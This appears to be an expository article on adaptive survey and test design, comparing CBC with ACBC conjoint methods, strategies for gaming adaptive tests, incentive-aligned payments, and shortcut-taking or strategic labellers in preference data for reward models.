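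Analysts can also use recorded selection probabilities to correct estimates without relying on the reward model. If the program selected a pair with a probability of 2 percent, the analyst can count its label 50 times when estimating an average over the whole pool. This works only if every candidate had some chance of selection. A program that always takes the top-ranked pair gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weighting can recover what people would have said about them. Very small probabilities also cause problems because they give a few labels very large weights.

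A random subset avoids these difficulties. The company can begin with random pairs and then keep mixing in a small share until the end. Beginning this way provides the independent start that Danaf and colleagues require. The random pairs should come from the same pool as the selected ones and go to the same labellers, who should not know which are which. Selected pairs are a poor test of a reward model because the program often picks them for the uncertainty of the model's predictions. The company can measure how often the model's predictions match people's choices on 1,000 random pairs kept out of both training and selection, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. If 5 percent of the pairs are random, getting 1,000 of them requires 20,000 labels in total.

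## When people do not choose as the model assumes

Analysts can ignore how an adaptive program selected its questions only if their model of how people choose is correct. Sawtooth's researchers came to doubt the usual model after trying three times to make CBC adaptive. *A New Approach to Adaptive CBC* (Johnson and Orme, 2007) reports that none of the attempts succeeded consistently. Johnson and Orme suspect that many respondents were not weighing all the features.

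### Three attempts to adapt CBC

Johnson and two colleagues ran the first trial in 2003, using each person's own ratings of the features to design that person's choice questions. They tested the predictions on holdout tasks, which are choices kept out of the estimation. The adaptive questions predicted individual choices slightly less well than ordinary CBC but predicted market shares better. Predictions for two other groups, who got questions with more evenly balanced options, were worse on both measures unless the researchers also used the ratings to constrain the estimates.

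Johnson, Joel Huber and Orme described the second trial, a survey of 1,009 people about laptops, in a volume of Sawtooth Software conference papers (2005). In the adaptive groups, people first rated the levels of features such as brand. The program turned these ratings into rough partworths by assuming that all the features mattered equally, then used them to pick the questions that should reduce uncertainty the most. Half the sample saw only four features at a time, and the figures that follow are for the people who saw complete laptops.

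The adaptive questions were 1.99 times as efficient as ordinary ones when the researchers calculated efficiency with the rough partworths, but only 1.09 times as efficient when they used the partworths estimated from people's choices. The two sets of partworths had an average correlation of only 0.45. Price was about six times as important as the laptop's exterior material, so the assumption of equal importance was far off. A question that looks evenly balanced under the wrong partworths may be easy for the actual buyer.

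In the paper, subtitled "The Surprising Robustness of Standard CBC Designs", the adaptive questions led to correct predictions of 68 percent of holdout choices, against 71 percent for ordinary CBC. Their average error in predicting market shares was 6.5 percentage points, against 4.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both favored ordinary CBC.

In 2004 Johnson, Huber and Orme blamed the poor starting partworths. After a third trial in 2005, Johnson and Orme gave a different explanation, that extra efficiency under the logit model doesn't help if people don't choose as the model assumes. The 2004 results don't require this explanation, because there was hardly any extra efficiency when measured by the final partworths.

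### Buyers who look at only a few features

The logit model with additive partworths is compensatory, so a low enough price can make up for a weak battery. Under a non-compensatory rule, no other merit can make up for a missing or unacceptable feature. A simple example is the lexicographic rule, which *Beyond the Surface* describes as going through the features in order and stopping at the first one that separates the options. A buyer who follows it might pick the Dell whenever exactly one is on offer and look at memory only when there are several.

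Johnson and Orme had several reasons to think that people answer CBC surveys this way. In a survey they ran in 2007, respondents spent about 18 seconds on each question. Each question showed four laptops, each with nine features and a price. Anyone who read all 40 entries in that time would have had less than half a second for each.

They also counted how many of the survey's 37 feature levels they needed to explain each person's choices. For each respondent, they found the level most closely associated with the chosen laptops, such as the Dell brand, and set aside the choices it could explain. They repeated this with the remaining choices until none were left. Excluding answers of "none of these", one level was enough to explain all the choices of 11 percent of respondents, at most two levels were enough for 34 percent, and at most three for 80 percent.

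This is weak evidence that most people ignore nearly everything on the screen. Johnson and Orme simulated a respondent who weighed every feature exactly as the logit model assumes, and two levels were still enough to explain all 18 of that respondent's answers. A few levels can explain so much because every chosen laptop has ten, and any of them could be counted as the reason it was chosen. Someone who cares a lot about price will often pick the cheapest laptop, and one or two other levels can then account for the exceptions. The short answering times are better evidence of shortcuts, though they don't show which shortcuts people took.

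CBC questions also make shortcuts easy. Standard designs make the options in each question as different as possible, so with four brands and four laptops, each brand appears once. A buyer who insists on a Dell picks the one Dell every time. After 18 questions, the researcher knows that this buyer likes Dell but almost nothing about how much they would pay for a better battery. The buyer may not be taking a shortcut, because they might also insist on a Dell when they really shop.

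### How ACBC works

Johnson and Orme's answer was Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC), which first finds out what a person would consider buying and then asks for choices among those products. Its questions are less efficient than CBC's by the traditional measures. Sawtooth Software's *The Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC) Technical Paper* (2014) admits this but argues that those measures are the wrong standard when so many people screen products on a few features.

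In the 2007 laptop survey, respondents began by configuring the laptop they wanted from a menu, where better features cost more. The program then generated 40 laptops that each differed from the configured one in two to four features. It priced each laptop by adding up the prices of its features and raising or lowering the total by 7 or 20 percent. Better laptops therefore usually cost more, as they do in shops, but some were better value than the one the respondent had configured.

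Respondents next saw these laptops five at a time and marked each one as a possibility or not. After each screen, the program checked whether their answers suggested a rule. If someone had accepted only laptops with 4 gigabytes of memory, it could ask whether that was a must-have. If someone had rejected every laptop with a 3-hour battery, it could ask whether that was unacceptable. People using the older ACA software had often called a level unacceptable when they merely disliked it. ACBC therefore offered only rules that fitted the person's earlier answers, and let them confirm only one at a time. It then left out any remaining laptops that broke a confirmed rule. On average, respondents judged 32 of the 40 laptops and the rules removed the other eight.

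The laptops that survived went into a knockout tournament. Respondents picked the best of three, and the winners met in later rounds until one was left. With 16 laptops, this takes eight choices. The program greyed out any feature that all three laptops shared, often a must-have, which pushed people to compare the laptops on features they might otherwise have ignored. An optional last stage asked how likely they were to buy a few of the laptops, to help estimate when they would rather buy nothing.

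To estimate partworths, the analyst turns the interview answers into choices. Configuring a laptop becomes one choice for each feature, and each screening answer becomes a choice between the laptop shown and a minimum standard. The analyst then fits the usual logit model to these choices and the tournament choices together. Buyers can state non-compensatory rules in the interview, but the logit model is compensatory. If a buyer calls a 3-hour battery unacceptable, the partworth for that battery becomes strongly negative, but hierarchical Bayes pulls it towards the rest of the sample. In a market simulation, this buyer could still choose a laptop with that battery if the discount were large enough.

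### When the test rewards the shortcut

Johnson and Orme randomly assigned about 600 members of an internet panel to ACBC or an ordinary CBC survey with 18 questions. They dropped the fastest 5 percent and the slowest 10 percent of each group, which left 282 people for ACBC and 277 for CBC. The median ACBC interview took 11.6 minutes and the median CBC interview took 5.4 minutes.

Before the survey, everyone answered three ordinary holdout tasks, each with four very different laptops. They then chose among the three laptops they had picked in a fourth, harder task. Another 900 people answered 12 separate questions so the researchers could test predictions of market share.

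| Test | ACBC | CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary holdouts predicted correctly | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| Hard holdout predicted correctly | 60.8% | 50.0% |
| Average error in market shares, all 900 people | 4.52 points | 4.49 points |
| Same, fastest third | 5.24 points | 4.88 points |
| Same, slowest third | 4.42 points | 4.98 points |

ACBC was no better than CBC on the ordinary holdouts but clearly better on the hard one. To see why, suppose a respondent picks the Dell every time. CBC's estimates soon reflect this and predict all three ordinary holdouts correctly, because each contains exactly one Dell. In the hard holdout, all three laptops are Dells, so this person's CBC answers give no basis for predicting which one they will pick. Without other people's data, the prediction would be right one time in three. A respondent who weighs every feature is harder to predict on the ordinary holdouts,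 because their choices depend on many small judgements.

A survey can therefore score well on an ordinary holdout because it recorded a shortcut that it encouraged. A survey that gets people to think harder can even score worse if they answered the holdout tasks in a hurry. The estimates fit this explanation. Brand had an importance of 13.9 percent in the CBC results but only 8.1 percent in the ACBC results, where price was the most important feature at 19 percent.

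Johnson and Orme predicted before collecting the data that ACBC would do better than CBC on the hard holdout, which makes the result more convincing. They also argue that the test favoured CBC because a holdout task looks like a CBC question, but it partly favours ACBC too, because the hard holdout contains products the respondent already likes, and ACBC's questions focus on those products. The market shares are a more independent comparison. The slowest third of the outside group chose more consistently, and ACBC predicted their shares better, but the difference was only about half a point and was not tested for statistical significance.

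Sawtooth sells ACBC, so results from other settings matter. Johnson and Orme report a second study, for a client that made recreational equipment, in which ACBC correctly predicted 62.2 percent of hard holdouts and CBC 59.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. ACBC took 15 minutes and CBC took 5, and about 6 percent of people gave up during ACBC, compared with 1 percent during CBC. The client recruited the two groups a few weeks apart, so they may also have differed in other ways.

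Microsoft compared the methods when deciding whether to update a computer accessory, after a competitor released one with a better specification at the same price. The company planned to update its product if fewer than 25 percent of people preferred it to the competitor's. In *CBC vs. ACBC*, Chapman, Alford and colleagues had 400 people answer both a CBC and an ACBC survey in random order. CBC correctly predicted 70.5 percent of choices in an ordinary holdout, and ACBC 65.5 percent. The researchers also let 100 people choose one of the two products to keep. Both methods predicted these choices little better than chance, with 56 correct for CBC and 53 for ACBC.

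ACBC's prediction was closer to the sales figures that arrived six months later. ACBC had predicted that 33.0 percent of people would prefer Microsoft's product, and CBC had predicted 43.5 percent. The product took 34.6 percent of the two products' combined sales. This is only one comparison, and sales also depend on things like advertising and shop displays. Among the people offered a free product, 53 percent took Microsoft's, which was closer to CBC's prediction. Both predictions were above 25 percent, so Microsoft would have made the same decision with either method.

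### Real pizzas and food processors

A survey can also discourage shortcuts through incentive alignment, which means giving answers real consequences so that respondents benefit from answering carefully and truthfully, although not every payment rule achieves this. In *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (2024), Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, academics in Germany, tested whether combining incentive alignment with ACBC works better than using either alone. They judged each method by how well it predicted choices of products that people could receive.

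In the first study, 278 people, most of them under 30, answered questions about pizza menus in a university laboratory. Everyone then chose one of 16 menus as a test. Each person left with a voucher for a pizza menu and what remained of 15 euros in cash. In the groups with real consequences, a virtual coin toss decided whether the voucher was for the menu chosen in the test or for one from the survey. For CBC, the survey menu came from one of the 17 questions, drawn at random. For ACBC, it was the winner of the tournament. In the hypothetical ACBC group, the voucher was always for the menu chosen in the test.

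CBC with real consequences correctly predicted 22 percent of the test choices, hypothetical ACBC 33 percent, and ACBC with real consequences 49 percent. A random guess would be right about 6 percent of the time. The study had no hypothetical CBC group, so it can't show how much real consequences helped CBC. Later studies used other products and gave only some participants a reward. The table shows the share of test choices each method predicted correctly.

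| Product | Hypothetical CBC | CBC with real consequences | Hypothetical ACBC | ACBC with real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza menus | – | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| PlayStation bundles | – | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Food processors, average of three tests | 23% | 32% | 38% | 46% |
| Fitness trackers | – | – | 36% | 45% |

Only the food processor study compared all four methods. Real consequences raised accuracy by 10 points for CBC and 8 points for ACBC, and using ACBC instead of CBC raised it by 13 to 15 points. The two improvements roughly added up, with no significant interaction between them. But with only 100 to 110 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

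The PlayStation study was an exception, because CBC with real consequences beat hypothetical ACBC. ACBC still gave a higher average probability to the options people actually chose, so the result depends on the measure. Across the studies that compared these two methods, the researchers found no significant difference. Real consequences also barely improved predictions of how people would rank six food processors. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was about 0.3 for both versions of CBC and about 0.4 for both versions of ACBC.

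The methods differed most in their estimates of how much people would pay. For food processors, the average estimate of the most a typical person would pay was 370 euros with hypothetical CBC and 357 with real consequences, but only 193 with hypothetical ACBC and 169 with real consequences. A manufacturer could set very different prices depending on which survey it used. No sales figures showed which estimate was right, but ACBC better predicted how many people in a separate sample would choose each product or buy nothing. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues suspect that the lower estimates come from the way ACBC adds up feature prices and varies the total, which a fixed CBC survey could also do.

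Better predictions also cost more in total. The researchers used quotes from two market research companies to calculate the cost of each percentage point of accuracy above chance. In surveys of 100 people, it was 512 euros for hypothetical CBC, 306 for CBC with real consequences, 260 for hypothetical ACBC and 211 for ACBC with real consequences. Hypothetical CBC nevertheless had the lowest total cost, and ACBC with real consequences had the highest. In surveys of more than 400 people, hypothetical ACBC gave the most accuracy for the money, because the cost of rewards grows with every participant. These calculations assume that accuracy stays the same as the sample grows.

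Some companies don't need the extra accuracy. Brand and Baier reviewed recent studies and analysed an ACBC survey of 205 people about online shopping. They concluded that CBC can usually identify the most popular features with less effort, while ACBC is better suited to complex products and to finding people's second choices and the features they won't accept. Sawtooth itself recommends ACBC only for products with about five or more features.

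### Why ACBC predicts better

ACBC differs from CBC in many ways, so when it predicts better, it is hard to tell which difference helped. It shows people more relevant products, and they often enjoy it more, but it also takes longer and collects more answers.

Enjoyment is probably not the main cause. When respondents in the laptop study compared the survey with other internet surveys, ACBC scored 3.9 out of 5 and CBC scored 3.7, even though ACBC took twice as long. But respondents in the recreational equipment study found ACBC more monotonous than CBC, and ACBC still did at least as well on the hard holdout. In the food processor study, real consequences improved predictions without making the survey significantly more enjoyable.

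Extra data probably explains part of the improvement. In the laptop study, a CBC respondent answered 18 questions, while an ACBC respondent chose levels for nine features, judged an average of 32 laptops and then played the tournament. When Johnson and Orme estimated ACBC partworths from each person's answers alone, the partworths still predicted 57 percent of the hard holdouts, compared with 50 percent for CBC with hierarchical Bayes, which also borrows information from other people. ACBC also had smaller errors with samples of only 25 people (6.3 points versus 6.9), as one would expect if each person had provided more information.

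Asking more CBC questions would probably not have closed the gap. In the laptop study, CBC predictions stopped improving after about 12 of the 18 questions. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their CBC groups, whereas ACBC usually predicted best when they used every stage. Changing the type of question may keep people from settling into a routine. But a CBC survey that took 12 minutes and varied its format would be a fairer comparison than one that took five minutes and repeated the same kind of question.

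Longer interviews can also mean more careful answers. Real consequences increased the time people spent on each ACBC task by about 5 percent, and by 9 percent when configuring a product. That suggests participants understood that their early answers would affect the final reward. The increase in time was small, but accuracy rose by 8 to 16 points. Either a little extra care improves accuracy a lot, or real consequences also change answers in ways that time doesn't measure, for example by making people pay more attention to price.

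ACBC respondents chose more consistently, which is the evidence for relevance. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues estimated that ACBC answers followed the fitted partworths about 50 percent more strongly, relative to random error, than CBC answers did. But some ACBC questions are also simpler, since respondents only answer yes or no to each product during screening, and simpler questions produce fewer errors.

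Leaving out individual stages gives no clear answer either. Configuring the product contributed the most to predictions in the laptop study and the least in the recreational equipment study, where price mattered less. Leaving out answers that shaped later questions can also bias the estimates, as Johnson and Orme acknowledge. A better experiment would give everyone the same stages and number of questions but build half of the surveys around a product someone else had configured, so that any difference in accuracy would come from relevance.

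### Shortcuts in preference labels

A company that collects preference labels usually tests its reward model on labels kept out of training. Testing on random pairs prevents bias from the way a program selects pairs, but it doesn't detect labellers' shortcuts. If labellers save time by picking the longer response, they will do the same in the test pairs, just as buyers who always pick Dell also pick it in ordinary holdout questions.

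Suppose labellers pick the longer response in a share $s$ of pairs without reading closely. In the rest they read carefully and pick the better response with probability $a$. To keep things simple, suppose that length and quality are unrelated. A reward model that has learned only "longer is better" agrees with every shortcut label and half of the careful ones. A perfect judge of quality agrees with half of the shortcut labels and a share $a$ of the careful ones. The length rule therefore scores higher on held-out labels when

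$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} > \frac{s}{2} + (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{that is, when } s > 1 - \frac{1}{2a}$$

Shortcuts must account for more than half of the labels before this happens if careful labellers are always right, but only a little over a third if careful labellers are right 75 percent of the time. Shortcuts have an advantage in such a test because they are easy to apply consistently, while careful judgements of quality vary.

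The next table assumes that 40 percent of labels come from the shortcut and that careful labellers are right 75 percent of the time. It also assumes that when both responses are equally long, labellers who normally go by length will guess.

| Test pairs | Agreement with "longer is better" | Agreement with a perfect judge of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 70% | 65% |
| Pairs of equal length | 50% | 65% |

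A real reward model would probably learn some of each. But a company that chose between reward models by their agreement on random pairs would favour the one that relied more on length, and a language model trained with it would write longer answers. Pairs of equal length expose the problem because the reward model can't use length to choose between them, just as the hard holdout prevented the use of brand.

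This test works only for shortcuts that the company has thought of. Johnson and Orme's hard holdout is more general, because it asks each person to choose among their own earlier winners, and nobody has to guess what those winners have in common. A company could do the same by asking a labeller to judge several pairs of responses to one prompt and later to choose among the winners. If the labeller always picks responses with bullet points, all the winners may have them, and then the last choice has to depend on something else. The method works less well for length, since the labeller can still pick the longest of several long responses. The winners will often be close in quality too, so even a good reward model will make more mistakes on them than on random pairs.

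Johnson and Orme's simulated respondent shows that even if a simple rule explains many of a labeller's choices, this is weak evidence that the labeller is following the rule. Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, so a careful labeller may also pick them most of the time. The company can compare its ordinary labellers with people who have been paid to take their time over the same pairs. If the careful group picks the longer response in 55 percent of pairs and the ordinary labellers do so in 75 percent, the difference suggests that the ordinary labellers are using a shortcut.

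Some labellers may have rules that they would defend on reflection, such as rejecting any medical answer with a dangerous mistake, however well written it is. A reward model can learn such a rule more easily than a conjoint model can, because its score doesn't have to be a sum of separate features. But if only one response in a pair has a dangerous mistake, the label provides no information about which style the labeller prefers. A company could follow ACBC by first asking labellers whether each response is acceptable, then asking them to compare only the acceptable ones. It should check any stated rule against the labeller's actual choices, since ACA's respondents were too quick to call things unacceptable. It should also keep the rejected responses in the training data, or the reward model will have no examples to learn the rule from.

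## People who answer strategically

Labellers and buyers who take shortcuts want to save effort. A strategic person may think hard about a question and still give a false answer, because in an adaptive questionnaire each answer counts towards the result and also helps determine the next question. Someone who cares enough about later questions may accept a loss on the current one to influence them.

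### Failing on purpose

In 1993 the psychometrician Howard Wainer pointed out a weakness in adaptive tests that let people change their answers at the end. A test-taker could answer every item wrong on purpose, so that the program kept choosing easier ones, and then go back and correct them all.

Whether this strategy raises the score depends on how the program estimates ability. Suppose someone with an ability of 1 tries it on a 30-item test where, for simplicity, every item has a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 1.5. This person has a 93 percent chance of getting all 30 right on review. If they do, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, so the program has to replace it with a ceiling, here 3.5. A Bayesian estimate with a standard normal prior stays much lower, because answering easy items correctly is weak evidence of high ability.

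| Scoring method | True ability | Estimate, 30 right | Estimate, 29 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, ceiling of 3.5 | 1.00 | 3.50 | −0.76 |
| Bayesian | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.49 |

Under maximum likelihood scoring, the strategy will probably work, but a single slip leaves the estimate far too low. Under Bayesian scoring, this person ends up worse off whether or not they slip.

Published results are similarly mixed. Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, used simulations and live tests and found that the strategy raised some scores and lowered others, depending partly on the scoring method, the person's ability and how well they carried out the plan. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, advise against trying it. In their analysis of a 30-item test, able people always lost,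 because even a perfect score on easy items gave them only a moderate ability estimate. Less able people gained at most 0.2 units of ability, and one slip usually turned that gain into a loss. Anyone who accidentally left the test before making the corrections could lose 8 units or more.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found nearly the reverse. They simulated 10,000 people taking a 30-item test with unrestricted review. Able people tended to gain from failing on purpose, while weaker people tended to lose. The results probably differ because Cui and colleagues used maximum likelihood scoring and gave every perfect record an ability of 3.5, however easy the items were. Scores rose by only 0.13 on average because large losses offset large gains. The typical error was 0.87, compared with 0.22 for honest test-takers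 who could not review.

Failing on purpose also takes time, because the test-taker has to work out the right answer to avoid it. Cui and colleagues found that picking answers at random and correcting them later worked about as well, with an average gain of 0.21. But both strategies produce very imprecise scores, with an average standard error of 2.75 for people who failed on purpose and 1.31 for those who answered at random, compared with 0.21 for honest test-takers. A testing organisation could decline to report a score with such a large error.

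### The next question as a hint

Kingsbury described a less risky strategy in 1996. If the next item looks easier than the last one, the last answer was probably wrong, so the test-taker goes back and picks a different option.

Cui and colleagues simulated people who did this whenever the difficulty fell by at least 0.5. The hint eliminates one of five options, so it raises the chance of a correct guess from 20 to 25 percent. Average scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations of ability. The gain could be larger for people who have already ruled out another option, since the hint raises their chance from 25 to 33 percent.

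But the simulated people always noticed the drop in difficulty, and real people often don't. Cui and colleagues cite a 2002 trial with adaptive vocabulary tests in which people were not very good at telling which of two items was harder. This gets more difficult as the test goes on, because the ability estimate settles and successive items become closer in difficulty.

### Review in blocks

A test that adapts after every answer can limit the damage from strategic answers by using a rule from multistage tests that lets people review a block of items only until they start the next one. They can still fail a whole block on purpose, but they can correct those answers only before moving on, and the program then uses the corrected answers to choose the next items.

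*A 'Rearrangement Procedure' for Administering Adaptive Tests When Review Options Are Permitted* (Papanastasiou, 2001) describes another defence. People may change a few answers at the end of the test. The program then leaves out some of the items that came after each changed answer, because it chose them for an estimate that no longer applies. In Papanastasiou's simulations, this reduced bias under maximum likelihood scoring but not under Bayesian scoring.

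Cui and colleagues compared the two defences. The table gives the typical error in estimated ability for people using each strategy.

| Review allowed | Failing on purpose | Random answers first | Next item as a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any item | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Five changes, with rearrangement | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Within two blocks of 15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Within three blocks of 10 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
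| Within six blocks of 5 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

With six blocks, scores were almost as accurate as in a test without review. People could still use the next item as a hint, which raised scores by 0.05 on average. Blocks also give test-takers less freedom than a paper test, where people can return to any question until time runs out.

### Extra effort at the start

Test-preparation companies advise people to spend more time on the first five or ten items of an adaptive test. People who follow this advice don't give false answers, but they exploit the same feature of the test.

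The order of mistakes does matter. The strong student who misread the first item of an adaptive test had an estimated ability of only 0.6 after five items. If the student had missed only the fifth item, the estimate would have been 1.2, because the four correct answers would have been to harder items.

Ivie (2007), in *Test taking strategies in computer adaptive testing that will improve your score*, found evidence for the advice. In an experiment, people who received information on how to do better got higher scores, though the gains could have come from parts of the information that weren't about the early items. Ivie's simulations are more direct evidence about those items. They varied the item bank, how the program chose the first items and whether a test-taker's ability was artificially boosted, and the results also supported the advice. Ivie compared the resulting gains with average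 scores on the GRE, the American graduate school test, and concluded that they could get someone admitted whose true ability might not have been enough.

The advice probably helps strong students most, since they lose the most from a bad start, according to Rulison and Loken. Spending extra time on early items also leaves less for later ones. On a test like the ASVAB, which scores unfinished items roughly as random guesses, someone who runs out of time could lose more than they gained.

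### Memorized questions

Learning the questions from other people's earlier tests can help a test-taker more than any clever way of answering. In 1994, soon after the GRE became adaptive, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take it and memorize questions, then showed the results to the Educational Testing Service, which ran the test. The Service cut back its testing schedule and sued Kaplan.

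A small group can collect many questions if the program uses its best items often. Suppose 20 percent of test-takers see a particular item. If ten people take the test and report what they remember, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of them saw it. If only 1 percent of test-takers see the item, the chance is about 10 percent, and the group would need about 220 people to reach 89 percent. Limiting how often each item appears therefore makes memorization much harder but doesn't prevent it, especially among people of similar ability, who tend to see the same items.

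### When refusing pays

People may gain by giving false answers to a preference survey once the answers have real consequences, even though the survey has no answer key to memorize. Suppose a bag is worth 12 euros to someone, and a researcher offers it for 10. They gain 2 euros by accepting. If they refuse, the program offers the bag for 5, and they can gain 7. A person who sees this coming will refuse first and buy later. The program will then wrongly estimate that the bag is worth between 5 and 10 euros to them.

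Researchers usually draw one answer at random at the end of the survey and carry out only that one. In a fixed survey this rewards honesty, because an answer matters only if the researcher draws it, and a false answer then gives the person something they like less. In an adaptive survey the first answer also affects what the second question offers. For example, a program with two questions might start at a price of 10 euros, then raise it to 15 after a yes or lower it to 5 after a no.

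| Survey | Answers | Gain if question 1 counts | Gain if question 2 counts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 10, then 5 | Honest: yes, yes | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Fixed: 10, then 5 | False: no, yes | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Adaptive: 10, then 15 | Honest: yes, no | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive: 10, then 5 | False: no, yes | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

In general, let $p_t$ be the chance that question $t$ counts, $a_t$ the answer to it and $g_t$ the gain. The person's average gain is

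$$p_1 g_1(a_1) + p_2 g_2(a_2) \ \text{ in the fixed survey}, \qquad p_1 g_1(a_1) + p_2 g_2(a_2; a_1) \ \text{ in the adaptive one}$$

The extra $a_1$ in the last term gives people a reason to lie. In this example, the researcher could make honesty the best strategy by letting the first question count at least 78 percent of the time, but people would then have little reason to take the second one seriously.

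Even in a fixed survey, random payment works only under certain assumptions. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014), in *Incentives in Experiments*, note that it supports honest answers if people maximize expected utility, meaning they weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. Otherwise it can fail, for instance because people treat the whole survey as one lottery and use some answers to hedge against others. They list experiments in which the method worked and others in which it did not.

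Most adaptive surveys are much harder to exploit than one that moves a single price up and down. To mislead a polyhedral program, a respondent would have to predict how an answer changes an ellipsoid in a dozen dimensions. But this complexity also prevents respondents from confirming that honesty is in their interest, and someone who wrongly suspects a trick may give false answers that help nobody. The likelihood argument for ignoring adaptive selection doesn't cover strategic answers, because it requires each answer to depend only on the question and the person's preferences.

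### Separating the payment from the questions

A procedure called Prince removes the reason to lie by fixing the choice that counts before the interview begins. Each person draws a sealed envelope containing one choice, such as the bag for 7 euros or no bag, and keeps it during the interview. The researcher asks which option to pick for each choice the envelope might contain, then opens it at the end and follows those instructions. Falsely refusing the bag at 10 euros can't lead to an offer of 5, because the choice is already in the envelope. If the lie has any effect, it makes the researcher pick the option the person likes less.

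In an adaptive survey, the envelope may contain a choice that the program never asked about, in which case the person decides on the spot. Researchers used the procedure with 80 students in Rotterdam in a survey where each answer changed the gambles in the next question. They played nine of the envelopes for real, and in eight cases the student's answers determined the choice. A separate experiment compared Prince with ordinary random payment, using two gambles worded so that the better one was hard to spot. Students using Prince chose the worse gamble 50 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the others. This suggests that Prince helps people concentrate, but the questions were fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how much strategic answering it prevents.

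Prince suits surveys about prices or gambles, where one answer can settle a range of choices. For example, anyone willing to pay 10 euros will also pay 7. Prince suits conjoint analysis less well. A conjoint survey can have millions of possible pairs, so the pair in the envelope would almost never come up in the interview. If everyone then decided on the spot, their survey answers would have no consequences.

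Conjoint researchers can base the reward on the estimated partworths instead. *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* proposes using them to rank a set of real products and giving the respondent the top one. As long as the set doesn't depend on the answers, false answers only make the respondent more likely to get the wrong product. An older method uses the partworths to estimate what one product is worth to the person, then draws a price at random. The person buys only if the estimate is at least as high as the price. If the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 euros and the product is worth 12 to the person, an accurate estimate gives an average gain of 3.60 euros. If false answers lower the estimate to 7, the average gain falls to 2.98, because the person no longer buys at prices between 7 and 12, which would still have been good deals.

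Both methods rely on accurate estimates and require respondents to trust a calculation they can't see. Some other payment rules create new ways to cheat. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues describe two rules that pay respondents when their answers to some questions correctly predict their answers to others. Respondents could exploit these rules by choosing "none of these" every time, since their answers would be perfectly predictable, and the researcher would learn nothing.

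For ACBC, Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues made the winner of the tournament a possible reward. This is easier to understand, and because each stage shapes the next, a careless early answer can lead to a worse prize. They warn against basing the reward on one stage alone. If only the tournament counted, people might rush through the configuration and screening stages and then have to choose among products they don't want. If only the configured product counted, people couldn't say that they wouldn't buy it.

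The rule still leaves room for false answers. A respondent who has already seen their favourite laptop could reject all the others during screening, skip most of the tournament and still get the same prize. The program would then treat many laptops they found acceptable as unacceptable. The reward therefore encourages honesty about the favourite much more than about the rest. Incentives can still be worth using. *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, a notice from the German university OVGU, describes a meta-analysis of 12,980 participants which found that incentives improved predictions by 12 percent.

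### When the respondent has a larger stake

Payments like these have little effect on people who have more to gain from the survey's result than from the reward, such as job applicants taking a personality test. If the test asks how strongly they agree with "I finish my work on time", they can all agree strongly. Forced-choice tests try to prevent this by asking which of two equally flattering statements describes the person better, such as "I finish my work on time" or "I get on well with strangers". Some of these tests, including one that the US Army uses, are adaptive and choose each pair according to the person's earlier answers.

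Two statements can be equally flattering in general and still differ for a particular job. If one is about punctuality, an applicant for an accounting post will guess that it matters more than the other, and an applicant for a sales post will guess that it matters less. Adaptation doesn't expose this kind of faking. An applicant who consistently pretends to be very punctual gets pairs suited to very punctual people, and their answers fit the model well. Their standard error can be small, whereas people who fail test items on purpose get a large one. To detect the faking, the employer needs outside evidence, such as how the person behaves once hired.

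### Labellers who want to steer a model

Labellers may also care more about the result than about their fee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labellers among the sources of bad labels. A labeller with strong political views could choose the response that favours their side even when it is less accurate. If a company trains a model on these labels, millions of users may get answers that lean the same way.

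Labellers can also gain by lying about responses they don't much care about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that pooled training can act like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Suppose three labellers rank responses in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. If two of A's supporters falsely label C as better than B, A wins with 6 points, against 5 for B and 4 for C.

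Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied how much strategic answers can affect a model in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their setup, $k$ labellers each judge a fixed set of pairs, and the company wants the model that gives the labellers the highest average utility. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by reporting false preferences. They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the labeller disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

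They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, it could lose 99 percent. They treat training as an election in the proof. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate either always follows the same voter or only ever chooses between the same two options. Following one labeller may give the other 99 poor results, and both fixed options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

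This result covers the worst case, which Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid by adding assumptions and accepting a small remaining incentive to lie. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five labellers give brevity weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the last one exaggerates and reports 9, the mean jumps from 0.54 to 2.16, but the median stays at 0.5. The method also allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. The incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller judges more pairs, provided those pairs cover all the features well.

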